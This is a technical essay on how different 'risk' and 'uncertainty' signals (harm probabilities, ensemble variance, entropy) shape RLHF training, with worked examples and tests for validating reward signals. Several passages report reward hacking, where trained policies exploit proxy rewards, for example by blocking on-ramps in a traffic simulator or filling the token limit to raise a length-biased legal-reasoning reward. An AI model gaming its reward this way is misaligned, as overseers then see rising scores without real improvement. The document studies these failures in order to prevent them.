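# How confusing risk scores with uncertainty changes alignment training

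## The quantities that are called risk or uncertainty

In alignment training, developers adjust a pretrained language model, which only continues text, so that it favours continuations that are useful and avoid doing harm. Most methods rely on a number that rates the model's responses. Developers have taken such numbers from many sources, including a classifier's estimate that a response is harmful, the disagreement among several scoring models, the disagreement among the people who label the data (the annotators), and the consistency of the model's own answers. Papers use the words "risk" and "uncertainty" for all of them.

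These quantities measure different things, so the effect of training depends on which one is used. Penalizing the estimated chance of harm steers a model away from responses that look harmful. If the penalty is on disagreement among scoring models, the model is steered away from responses that the scoring models have not learned to judge, including some that are safe.

### How a reward signal trains a policy

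The standard method of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers and keep a frozen copy as the reference model. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and annotators or another language model pick the better response in each pair.

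From these choices developers train a reward model, which gives a response *y* to a prompt *x* a score R(x, y). The usual fit is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between two scores means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that the higher-scoring response wins about 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. A reward therefore has no absolute zero that would mark a response as "safe". Each comparison also records only which response won, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this may hide how strongly the annotator preferred it.

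Now the loop can start. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Then the policy samples again. Left unchecked, this ends in reward hacking: the score rises and the thing it stands for does not improve. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the form that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives, training maximises

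E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the KL coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, developers include the penalty in the reward for each response. They subtract β times the difference between the log-probability that the policy gives the response and the one that the reference model gives it, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes. With β = 0.1, a response that the policy produces twice as often as the reference model has its reward reduced by about 0.07.

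For a fixed reward function, this objective has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(R(x, y)/β). The effect of a "risk" or "uncertainty" term added to the reward therefore depends on its size relative to β. At β = 0.1, for example, a penalty of 0.1 divides a response's odds against an unpenalised one by about 2.7. A term with the same value for every response to a prompt cancels out, so a score that depends only on the prompt cannot affect the choice among responses, however accurately it measures danger.

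Developers repeat RLHF on production systems as they revise the preference data, the safety policies and the reward model, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats it as a continuing process.

### What varies in each quantity

The easiest way to tell the quantities apart is to ask what each is a distribution over.

| Quantity | Definition | Distribution over |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability | Estimated chance that a response belongs to a harmful class | Outcomes in the world |
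| Expected harm | Probability of harm multiplied by its severity | Outcomes in the world, weighted by severity |
| Annotator disagreement | Variation in the judgements that different people give of one response | Annotators |
| Ensemble variance | Variance of the scores that several separately trained reward models give one response | Reward models |
| Reward spread | Variance of one reward function's scores across the responses a policy samples for one prompt | The policy's own samples |
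| Self-consistency | How often a model's sampled answers to one question agree | The policy's own samples |
| Token entropy | How evenly the policy spreads probability over the next word or word-piece | The policy's next token |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | The policy's own samples, grouped by meaning |

These quantities can vary independently. Suppose a user asks how to open a simple padlock without the key, and the policy samples twenty answers. All twenty may describe the same working method, so self-consistency is perfect and semantic entropy is zero. The reward model may give them nearly the same score, so the reward spread is tiny. Annotators may still be evenly divided over whether the answer is acceptable, and none of these figures determines how likely the answer is to help a burglar.

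Entropy appears under several names in the table because it applies to any probability distribution, so "the entropy is high" means little unless the writer says which distribution it describes. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats. It is zero when one outcome is certain and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when there are two equally likely outcomes.

Harm probability usually comes from a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or harmful. The model's score is a probability of harm only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the responses it scores at 70% are harmful. But developers mostly check calibration against annotators' labels, not observed injuries or thefts. If a guard model is trained on one randomly chosen annotator's verdict per response, and is well calibrated against such verdicts, its score is the share of people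 who would object to the response. A score of 0.5 may then reflect disagreement among people rather than an even chance of damage.

A reward model's scores also depend on chance differences in training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a 1–20 scale. For the preferred response in each pair, the median variance across the ten models ran from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about two points. The variance of an ensemble's raw scores includes differences that cannot affect training, since a reward model that scores everything two points higher expresses the same preferences. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response varied less, with a mean variance of 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning.

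Quantities computed from a policy's own samples describe the policy directly and the world only indirectly. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about chance events, such as rolling a six-sided die. Both models always named a possible result, but their token probabilities consistently diverged from the true odds. Such quantities are even further from measuring safety. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) states as a principle that neither token entropy nor the likelihood of a whole response is a safety signal by default.

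Semantic entropy corrects one defect of token entropy by ignoring differences in wording. To compute it, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same (a common test is whether each answer entails the other), adds up the probability in each group, and takes the entropy over the groups. "10 cents" and "$0.10" fall into one group. If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three another, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, however many phrasings occur. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both the gain and the remaining defect with a small Qwen model. The model's answers to an opinion question varied in wording but shared one stance, which semantic entropy handles correctly. Its answers to a mathematics question were wrong but agreed with each other, so semantic entropy would be low despite the error.

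That survey also distinguishes three terms that the literature often conflates. Uncertainty is the dispersion of the model's predictions, and there is no ground truth for it. Confidence is the model's degree of belief that its answer is correct, which one can check against the correct answer. Calibration is the agreement between such estimates and how often the answers are correct.

Confidence matters most when a model is allowed to decline questions. In selective prediction, a model declines some questions to lower its error rate on the rest. Declining because it cannot answer reliably is called abstention, which can look the same to a user as a safety refusal, where the model declines because an answer would be harmful.

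### Senses of "risk"

At least five meanings are in use:

- Harm probability: the chance that a response is harmful.
- Expected harm: that chance multiplied by how bad the harm would be.
- The bad tail of returns: how poor the results are in the worst few per cent of cases, often as their average, the conditional value at risk.
- Selective risk: the error rate among the questions that a model answers.
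- Degradation risk: the chance that an update makes the policy worse than the one it started from.

The first two senses can rank responses in opposite orders. A response with a 10% chance of harm of severity 1 has an expected harm of 0.1, while one with a 1% chance of harm of severity 20 has an expected harm of 0.2. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses the tail sense, which considers the shape of the distribution of costs as well as its mean. Selective risk is unrelated to harm. A model that answers questions about poisons has a selective risk of zero if all its answers are correct.

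Banerjee and colleagues define risk as degradation risk, the chance that an updated policy has lower true reward than the starting policy. In their toy example, a policy chooses among three options, and the option with the lowest true reward has the noisiest estimate, so it sometimes looks like the best. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy estimates and optimised a policy on each. Policies that ignored the noise did worse than the starting policy, a uniform random choice, in 39% of draws, while policies that took the variance into account did worse in 0.15%. Accounting for variance made updates much more reliable in this example, but if a starting policy often gives harmful answers, an update can have low degradation risk and leave them all in place.

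### One mean, two situations

Suppose a developer runs ten separately trained harm classifiers on two responses. One response is a joke about a religion, and every classifier gives it a harm probability of 0.5. The other is a message in regional slang. Five classifiers treat it as small talk and give it 0.05, and five treat it as an offer of drugs and give it 0.95.

The mean is 0.5 for both, and so is everything that one can compute from the mean. To see the difference, one splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

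entropy of the mean prediction = mean entropy of the single predictions + remainder.

The remainder is the mutual information between the label and the choice of classifier, which is the average amount one would learn about the label by finding out which classifier to believe. Many authors call the mean entropy "aleatoric" and the remainder "epistemic". Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the thing predicted, which more data of the same kind would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce.

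| | Joke | Slang message |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean entropy of the ten predictions | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| Remainder, before rounding of the parts | 0 | 0.495 |

The slang message needs more information. Someone who knows the slang can settle it, and labels for more messages like it would teach the classifiers to agree. More labels of the usual sort would at best confirm that the joke divides people, so it needs human review, a clearer rule, or a question to the user about the audience. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend collecting data where epistemic uncertainty is high, sending cases to people where aleatoric uncertainty is high, and abstaining where both are high.

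In the meantime, both responses have the same harm probability, and a system that withholds anything above 0.1 should withhold both. A reward that subtracts the mean harm probability penalises them equally. Subtracting the variance across classifiers instead lowers the reward by 0.2 for the slang message and by nothing for the joke. It also subtracts nothing for a response that all ten classifiers score at 0.99, so using that variance as a "risk penalty" would leave the most plainly harmful of the three responses unpenalised.

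The zero in the joke's column also needs careful interpretation, because ten classifiers that have learned nothing about religious jokes might all default to 0.5 and give the same zero. Agreement among models is evidence of knowledge only if the models would have disagreed without that knowledge.

### How the literature groups these quantities

Recent surveys list many of these quantities together. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for reinforcement learning and reward modelling in a table with a single column for the "uncertainty signal". The entries include the variance of a predicted reward distribution, the policy's semantic entropy, a posterior distribution over reward-model weights, the model's confidence scores and the entropy of its final prediction. These are based on distributions over annotators' preferences, reward models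 or the policy's own outputs. None of the table's entries is a distribution over harmful outcomes.

An appendix to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), headed "Uncertainty & Risk-Sensitive Alignment", groups together the aleatoric–epistemic distinction, semantic entropy, conditional value at risk, and the advice that a model should become risk-averse, by abstaining or asking for clarification, when the meanings of its predicted outcomes vary widely. According to the main text, models should distinguish epistemic uncertainty from intrinsic risk. This is hard to do with semantic entropy alone.

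Grouping the quantities by purpose is acceptable, but it can mislead a reader who treats everything in the column as interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues explain in their text that the reward variance represents ambiguity in human data and the posterior represents the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Even a single quantity can enter training with opposite signs. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists methods that steer the policy away from responses with uncertain rewards, and others that add an exploration bonus for uncertainty because such responses are the most informative to label.

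### Can aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty be separated?

The textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that no amount of training data lets a model predict heads with better than 50% probability. But an observer who knew the coin's exact physical state could do better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation. Most writers accept this, but they disagree over whether the distinction is coherent and measurable once a model is chosen.

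*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that popular definitions of uncertainty contradict each other. In its main example, a more extreme version of the slang message, a learner has concluded that the probability of an event is either 0 or 1 but cannot tell which. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still plausible, because only two remain. A third definition measures distance from the training data, so the result depends on what the data contained. Conversation further blurs the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. The release date of the first Harry Potter film varies by country, so when a question names no country, more training cannot remove the uncertainty, but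 a follow-up question can.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes a more formal objection. It proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty (the mutual information in the worked example) is incompatible with the usual definition ("more training data reduces it"). In a moderation version of the proof's construction, a rule is equally likely to forbid or allow a certain type of request, and the training data contain no request of that type. All 0.693 nats of the uncertainty are mutual information, and therefore epistemic. A million more ordinary examples would not reduce it, but one labelled example of the missing type would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. If the type does occur in training, but only in a fraction η of examples,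 the developer needs on the order of 1/η examples before the uncertainty starts to fall appreciably.

The same paper gives a reason to distrust ensembles as a measure of uncertainty. When training drives every member to the same predictor, their disagreement shrinks to zero even though the real uncertainty hasn't changed. In one experiment, the ensemble's estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed constant. When the members instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, their variance reflects the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. According to *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), a model with unnoticed bias also overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. A developer who trusted these estimates would stop collecting data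 too early.

Measurements on image classifiers support the sceptics, at least for the entropy formula. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the formula to twelve methods on the ImageNet dataset. Its two parts should have been largely unrelated, but their rank correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the data, but the researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Two estimators built separately, one specialised in detecting unfamiliar images, had a rank correlation of only 0.15, so the near-duplication comes from the formula and not from the images.

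In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) start from the decision instead. They argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers want, and that the remainder in the entropy formula is only an estimate, sometimes a very poor one, of how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. They define uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, which gives variance under squared error and entropy under logarithmic loss. This definition allows the joke and the slang message to be compared without either disputed word. If the choice is between showing and withholding a response, and either mistake brings the same loss, both have an expected loss of 0.5. Learning which group of classifiers is right would cut the expected loss to 0.05 for the slang message, but no choice among the classifiers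 would change it for the joke.

Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the distinction remains useful for choosing which examples to label, if authors state what they mean by it. The best case for keeping it comes from systems that learn each kind of uncertainty from a different source. Mukherjee and colleagues took the epistemic signal from disagreement among several prediction heads and trained a separate output to predict annotator disagreement. On restaurant reviews, with the small language model DistilBERT, that output's correlation with how often annotators marked an attribute as unknown was 0.74, against 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. The comparison favors the new method because only its output was trained on annotators' disagreement. The epistemic signal had a weaker correlation with actual errors, at 0.25 on the reviews, slightly above the ensemble's 0.20, and only 0.09 on a dataset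 of emotions with 28 categories.

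## Testing whether one signal can replace another

A single number is enough for some purposes. Suppose a moderation system must show or withhold a response, and its developer has set a penalty of 9 for showing a harmful response and 1 for withholding a harmless one. If the response is harmful with probability p, the average penalty is 9p for showing it and 1 − p for withholding it, so the system should withhold it whenever p exceeds 0.1. It should withhold both the joke and the slang message from the previous section, even though the classifiers agreed about one and split over the other. For any single decision with fixed penalties, only expected utility matters, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability.

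Training differs from the moderation decision in two ways. First, it favours the responses with the highest scores, and many of those score highly because the scorer has overrated them. If 100 equally good responses get scores with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the top score is too high by about 2.5 on average, even though the average error is zero. Second, training repeats. Each update makes overrated responses more common in the next batch, and the responses become less and less like the scorer's training data. In the moderation example, the classifier's mistakes don't affect which response arrives next.

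*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a traffic simulator. When humans drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a sensible reward for a small fleet of autonomous cars. But cars trained on that reward block the on-ramps, which speeds up highway traffic and leaves the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely. The researchers found the same pattern in a language model, with a small reward model as the training signal and a larger one as the "true" reward. The two rewards correlated on the starting policy's responses, but training on the small one with no penalty for moving away from that policy cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

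### Four ways in which two signals can differ

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows which differences between signals matter. In the notation that Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the optimal policy π\* gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, this means that

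π\*(A | x) / π\*(B | x) = [π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)] · exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β).

The reward appears only as the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, divided by β. We can therefore test whether one signal can replace another by comparing the differences they give.

| New signal compared with the old one | Effect on the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Constant shift: differs by the same amount for every response to a prompt | None |
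| Rescaling: equals the old signal times a positive constant *a* | Same as dividing β by *a* |
| Same ranking, different gaps | Shifts probability among the responses |
| Different ranking, or opposite sign | Trains different behaviour |

If the new signal is r(x, y) + c(x), a constant shift for each prompt, then c(x) cancels from every gap. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two such rewards have the same optimal policy. For example, a penalty for reward uncertainty doesn't change the optimal policy if the uncertainty is equal for all responses to a prompt. *Learning from World Feedback* similarly notes that, in planning, a model that is wrong by the same amount on every candidate plan still ranks the plans correctly, however large the error.

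A constant shift in rewards can matter in real training, which stops short of the optimum. A basic policy-gradient update raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, but it gives every sampled response a large upward push, and in a small batch these pushes don't cancel. The resulting noise can hide the useful differences between responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work normalised rewards to average zero for each prompt to reduce this variance.

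**Rescaling.** Doubling the whole reward has the same effect as halving β. The ranking of responses stays the same, but the policy moves further from the reference model. This can do damage if the reward contains errors, because the impact of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). The equivalence holds only if the factor applies to the whole reward. If the reward is a helpfulness score minus a harm penalty, doubling the penalty alone changes the gaps between responses' rewards and may change their ranking. If the factor varies by prompt, as when a developer divides each prompt's rewards by their spread, each prompt has its own β.

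The exponential turns score gaps into odds, so two signals that rank every pair of responses the same way can still produce different policies. Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is the share of comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score, so it cannot detect this difference. It also counts all mistakes equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that some reward errors do no harm and others speed up learning. If the policy often produces a mediocre response and rarely an excellent one, an accurate reward for the mediocre response can keep the policy producing it for a very long time, while too low a reward moves the policy away from it. In the paper's experiments with language models, versions of ranking accuracy that accounted for how harmful each mistake was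 usually predicted the result of RLHF better than the plain version, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The same theory gives a reason not to rely on the optimum alone. Shang and colleagues proved that errors on responses with a very low starting probability hardly affect the policy during a limited amount of training, but the threshold for "very low" shrinks exponentially as training continues. At the optimum, such errors can dominate. For example, if the reference model produces one response almost every time and another once in a million draws, the optimal policy makes them equally likely when the rare response's reward is 13.8β higher, which is only about 1.4 points at β = 0.1.

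The new signal may rank responses differently from the old one, favouring responses that the old one would have discouraged. This is easy to miss when the two signals have similar names or when one is a function of the other.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give a refusal, a careful answer or a dangerous answer to a prompt, with harm probabilities p of 0.01, 0.40 and 0.98. One developer penalises p, while another penalises its entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), because they think a policy should avoid responses whose safety is uncertain. The entropies for the three responses are 0.056, 0.673 and 0.098 nats. The table gives the optimal policy for each penalty and for three variants of the harm penalty that correspond to the other cases.

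| Subtracted from the reward | Refusal | Careful answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 × p | 86.9% | 12.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 × p + 3 (constant shift) | 86.9% | 12.4% | 0.7% |
| 10 × p (rescaling) | 98.0% | 2.0% | under 0.1% |
| 5 × p² (same ranking, different gaps) | 68.6% | 30.8% | 0.6% |
| 5 × entropy of p (different ranking) | 53.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% |

The entropy penalty makes the dangerous answer more likely than it was before training, because the classifier is nearly certain about that answer. The penalty almost eliminates the careful answer, because the classifier is unsure whether it is safe. The average harm probability of the policy's responses falls from 46% to 6% under the harm penalty, but only to 44% under the entropy penalty.

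Squaring the harm probability keeps the ranking and hardly affects the dangerous answer, but it raises the careful answer's share from 12% to 31%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how useful the careful answer is. The change would matter to a developer who cares about needless refusals, but a test based on ranking alone would not detect it.

Entropy and harm probability are also harder to tell apart in practice than in this table. Entropy rises with the harm probability up to 0.5 and then falls. If every response in a test batch has a harm probability below 0.5, as may well happen with a fairly safe starting policy, both signals rank the batch identically. They rank two responses differently only if the two harm probabilities add up to more than 1, as those of the careful and the dangerous answer do. Among responses above 0.5, the one most likely to be harmful gets the smallest entropy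 penalty.

### Measuring agreement with the outcome

When one signal is a known function of another, a developer can use algebra to decide which case applies. For most pairs, such as self-consistency and harm, no such function exists, so the developer has to measure. To do this, the developer starts with a set of responses from the policy about to be trained, labeled with the real outcome, such as whether the code passed its tests or whether a specialist judged that the instructions would work. The developer must keep these labels out of the signal's training data.

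Two measures are common. With sᵢ for the signal's value on response i, and zᵢ equal to 1 if the response was harmful and 0 otherwise, the Pearson correlation is

ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²],

where s̄ and z̄ are averages. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. If two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful response wins five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the signal points the wrong way. *ARCHER* (2026), a method for training small language models to reason, uses both measures to check the parts of its reward against the correctness of the final answer.

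The four cases imply that both measures miss some differences between signals. AUC depends only on ranking, so it is identical for p and p². Correlation depends on the size of the gaps but is unaffected by rescaling the whole signal, so neither measure detects when a new signal is ten times larger, which in effect divides β by ten. Comparing the signal's typical gap between responses to the same prompt with β reveals this change in scale.

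### Pooled and within-prompt validity

A larger problem arises when the evaluator pools responses to many prompts. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A confidence score that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its pooled correlation with correctness is 0.90 and its pooled AUC is 0.95. Yet it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, so its AUC within questions is 0.5. Used as a reward, it only adds a constant for each question, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

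The researchers found a milder form of this in real models. They compared four ways of extracting confidence from nine models, using each to weight the votes when a model samples several answers and chooses the most common one. The best-calibrated method, asking the model for a yes-or-no verdict on its own answer, identified the correct response in 52.2% of same-question pairs and reduced the number of samples needed by 10%. Using the probability that the model assigned to "true" gave worse calibration, but identified the correct response in 62.3% of pairs and reduced the number of samples needed by 46%.

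Judges of response quality show the same gap. The covariance between a score and an outcome splits into two parts:

total covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + average covariance within prompts.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to choose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings when all prompts were pooled, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the top-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. About four-fifths of the variance in the reference ratings was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. The judge also gave identical scores in two-thirds of comparisons. In a separate test on pairs, asking it to compare two responses directly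 raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, so part of the weakness came from the coarse scoring scale.

Landesberg tested selection with a fixed judge and did no training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, explain why the within-prompt figure is also the relevant one for reinforcement learning. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its prompt. If a small update with learning rate η changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage under the training signal, then the change in average true reward is approximately

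η · E over prompts [covariance of true reward and training signal within the prompt].

Differences between prompts cancel out when advantages are calculated, so Ye and Benton compute the correlation of advantages for each prompt and average it over prompts. Measuring this cleanly took about 1,000 labelled samples. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for the human expert. Among grading instructions written in similar ways, those with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better stories. In some later rounds, however, the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was positive.

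Pooled validity still matters when a decision compares responses to different prompts, as when a developer filters a dataset or sets one threshold for blocking. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score from the scores of six reward models, then kept the top 30% of responses. This didn't change how responses to the same prompt ranked against each other, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can worsen the data selected for the next round of training.

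### Matched training runs

If two signals agree on a fixed set of responses, that is evidence about the first update, but comparing them directly requires training. The developer trains two policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts, number of steps and β, and changes only the signal. The score gaps between responses to the same prompt should be similar in size for both signals. Otherwise, the signal with larger gaps may move the policy further because of its scale rather than its content. The developer then judges both policies by the real outcome, since each signal will tend to favour the policy trained on it.

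*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training on three rewards, starting from a model with a true score of 0.731. After 150 steps on an exact reward, the true score rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Training on a verifier that gave too much credit ended with a verifier score of 0.940 but a true score of 0.667. The third reward checked only the final decision. Almost every response contained the right decision word, so responses to the same prompt got equal rewards, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. The true score drifted down to 0.714. A signal can therefore be right about every response and still fail in training because it gives responses to the same prompt equal rewards.

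A shuffled control makes the comparison more informative. In a training experiment on reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave one group of models the correct average rating for each prompt and another group the same ratings assigned to the wrong prompts. The shuffled targets had the same distribution but no information about the prompt, so the difference between the groups measured the value of that information. In the larger of the two model sizes, the correct targets improved the selected responses by 0.11 points, and the difference was positive in all five pairs of runs. Running each signal several times is worthwhile because Ye and Benton saw significant variation between runs that differed only in their random seed.

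### Measuring again as the policy moves

A signal that passes every test at the start may fail later, because the policy no longer produces the responses in the test set. Ye and Benton found that the correlation between the training signal and the expert's scores fell during reinforcement learning, and tended to fall faster for signals that were easier to exploit. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations while the true reward stayed near zero. Their correlation, recalculated throughout the run, was near zero and often slightly negative. The reward depended heavily on length, and the policy ended up filling its token limit.

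The decline can be avoided. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps of training. The reward's average calibration error on the policy's own changing answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a rival judge built on the same model. The policy improved less than these figures suggest. In 57% of cases, the eight answers sampled for a question were all right or all wrong, so neither reward could provide a useful difference in scores between them.

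Repeated measurement needs fresh labels for responses from the current policy. In the three-response example, these labels would reveal the problem with the entropy penalty, since early batches might contain no response above 0.5 and later ones would contain many.

### Cut-offs for accepting a signal

*Learning from World Feedback* turns the correlation test into a rule for both language models and robots. Under this rule, a developer should reject a signal if its correlation with the outcome is below 0.3 in absolute value or its AUC is below 0.65. A signal that passes should get the smallest weight that meets the safety target, and the developer should keep monitoring its AUC after deployment.

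The numbers come from one simulated study of robot navigation, in which penalizing a model's uncertainty increased collisions. That uncertainty signal had a correlation of 0.108 with closeness to obstacles and an AUC of 0.60 for collisions. The study reported only two other AUCs, 0.97 and 1.00, both for signals that reduced collisions. These results give good reason to distrust a signal that performs near chance. They give almost no evidence about where the limit should be, because any AUC cut-off between 0.60 and 0.97 would have sorted the three signals in the same way, and the study doesn't compare cut-offs. The study also used a planner that chose among routes with fixed models, so it did not test what happens when a policy learns to exploit the signal.

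Taking the absolute value of the correlation is a mistake if the developer then uses the signal without reversing its sign. A signal with a correlation of −0.8 with harm passes the test, but penalising it would encourage harm. The rule also doesn't require within-prompt figures, which can reverse the result. Landesberg's judge passes at 0.47 when pooled but fails at 0.27 within prompts. The rule can also reject a useful signal. The most useful confidence score in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues nearly halved the amount of sampling needed, but it would fail the 0.65 threshold because it ranked only 62.3% of same-question pairs correctly.

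How much correlation is enough depends on how far training moves the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound that makes this exact. Let g be the gain in the training signal, in standard deviations measured on the starting policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence from that policy, which grows faster than KL when a response becomes much more common. The true reward is certain to have improved if

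g > √((1 − ρ²) · χ²).

No policy can achieve a gain above √χ². At ρ = 0.3, a policy must achieve more than 95% of the largest gain possible for that amount of movement for the guarantee to apply, compared with 44% at ρ = 0.9. These are worst-case figures, so a policy may improve without meeting them. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training on the same reward reduced the true score to 9.16 without a penalty and raised it to 16.81 with the best KL coefficient. The reward's correlation with the true reward on the starting policy's responses was the same in both runs.

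## Training on the probability of harm

Harm probability is the signal in this field closest to what the developer of a safe model wants to reduce, and a guard model can estimate it for any response with little compute. How the developer turns this probability into a reward affects how hard training pushes on doubtful responses compared with plainly harmful ones, and determines which of the guard model's errors matter.

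### Four ways to use a harm score

Let p be the harm probability of a response. It can enter training in four ways:

- A threshold subtracts a fixed penalty from every response whose p reaches a cut-off.
- A proportional penalty subtracts λp, where λ is a weight that the developer chooses.
- A log-odds penalty subtracts a multiple of ln(p / (1 − p)), the raw number (or logit) that a classifier typically computes before converting it to a probability.
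- A constraint limits the average cost of the policy's responses, and training finds the weight of the penalty that keeps the average within the limit.

| Subtracted from the reward | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5, penalty 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 × p | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 4.95 |
| Log-odds of p | −9.2 | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a response scored 0.49 gets the same penalty as one scored 0.01. Rewording a response until its score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the penalty, but making it safer after that does not. A proportional penalty, λp, has no such jump. If p is well calibrated and all harmful responses are equally bad, λp is the expected loss, as in the decision to show or withhold a response.

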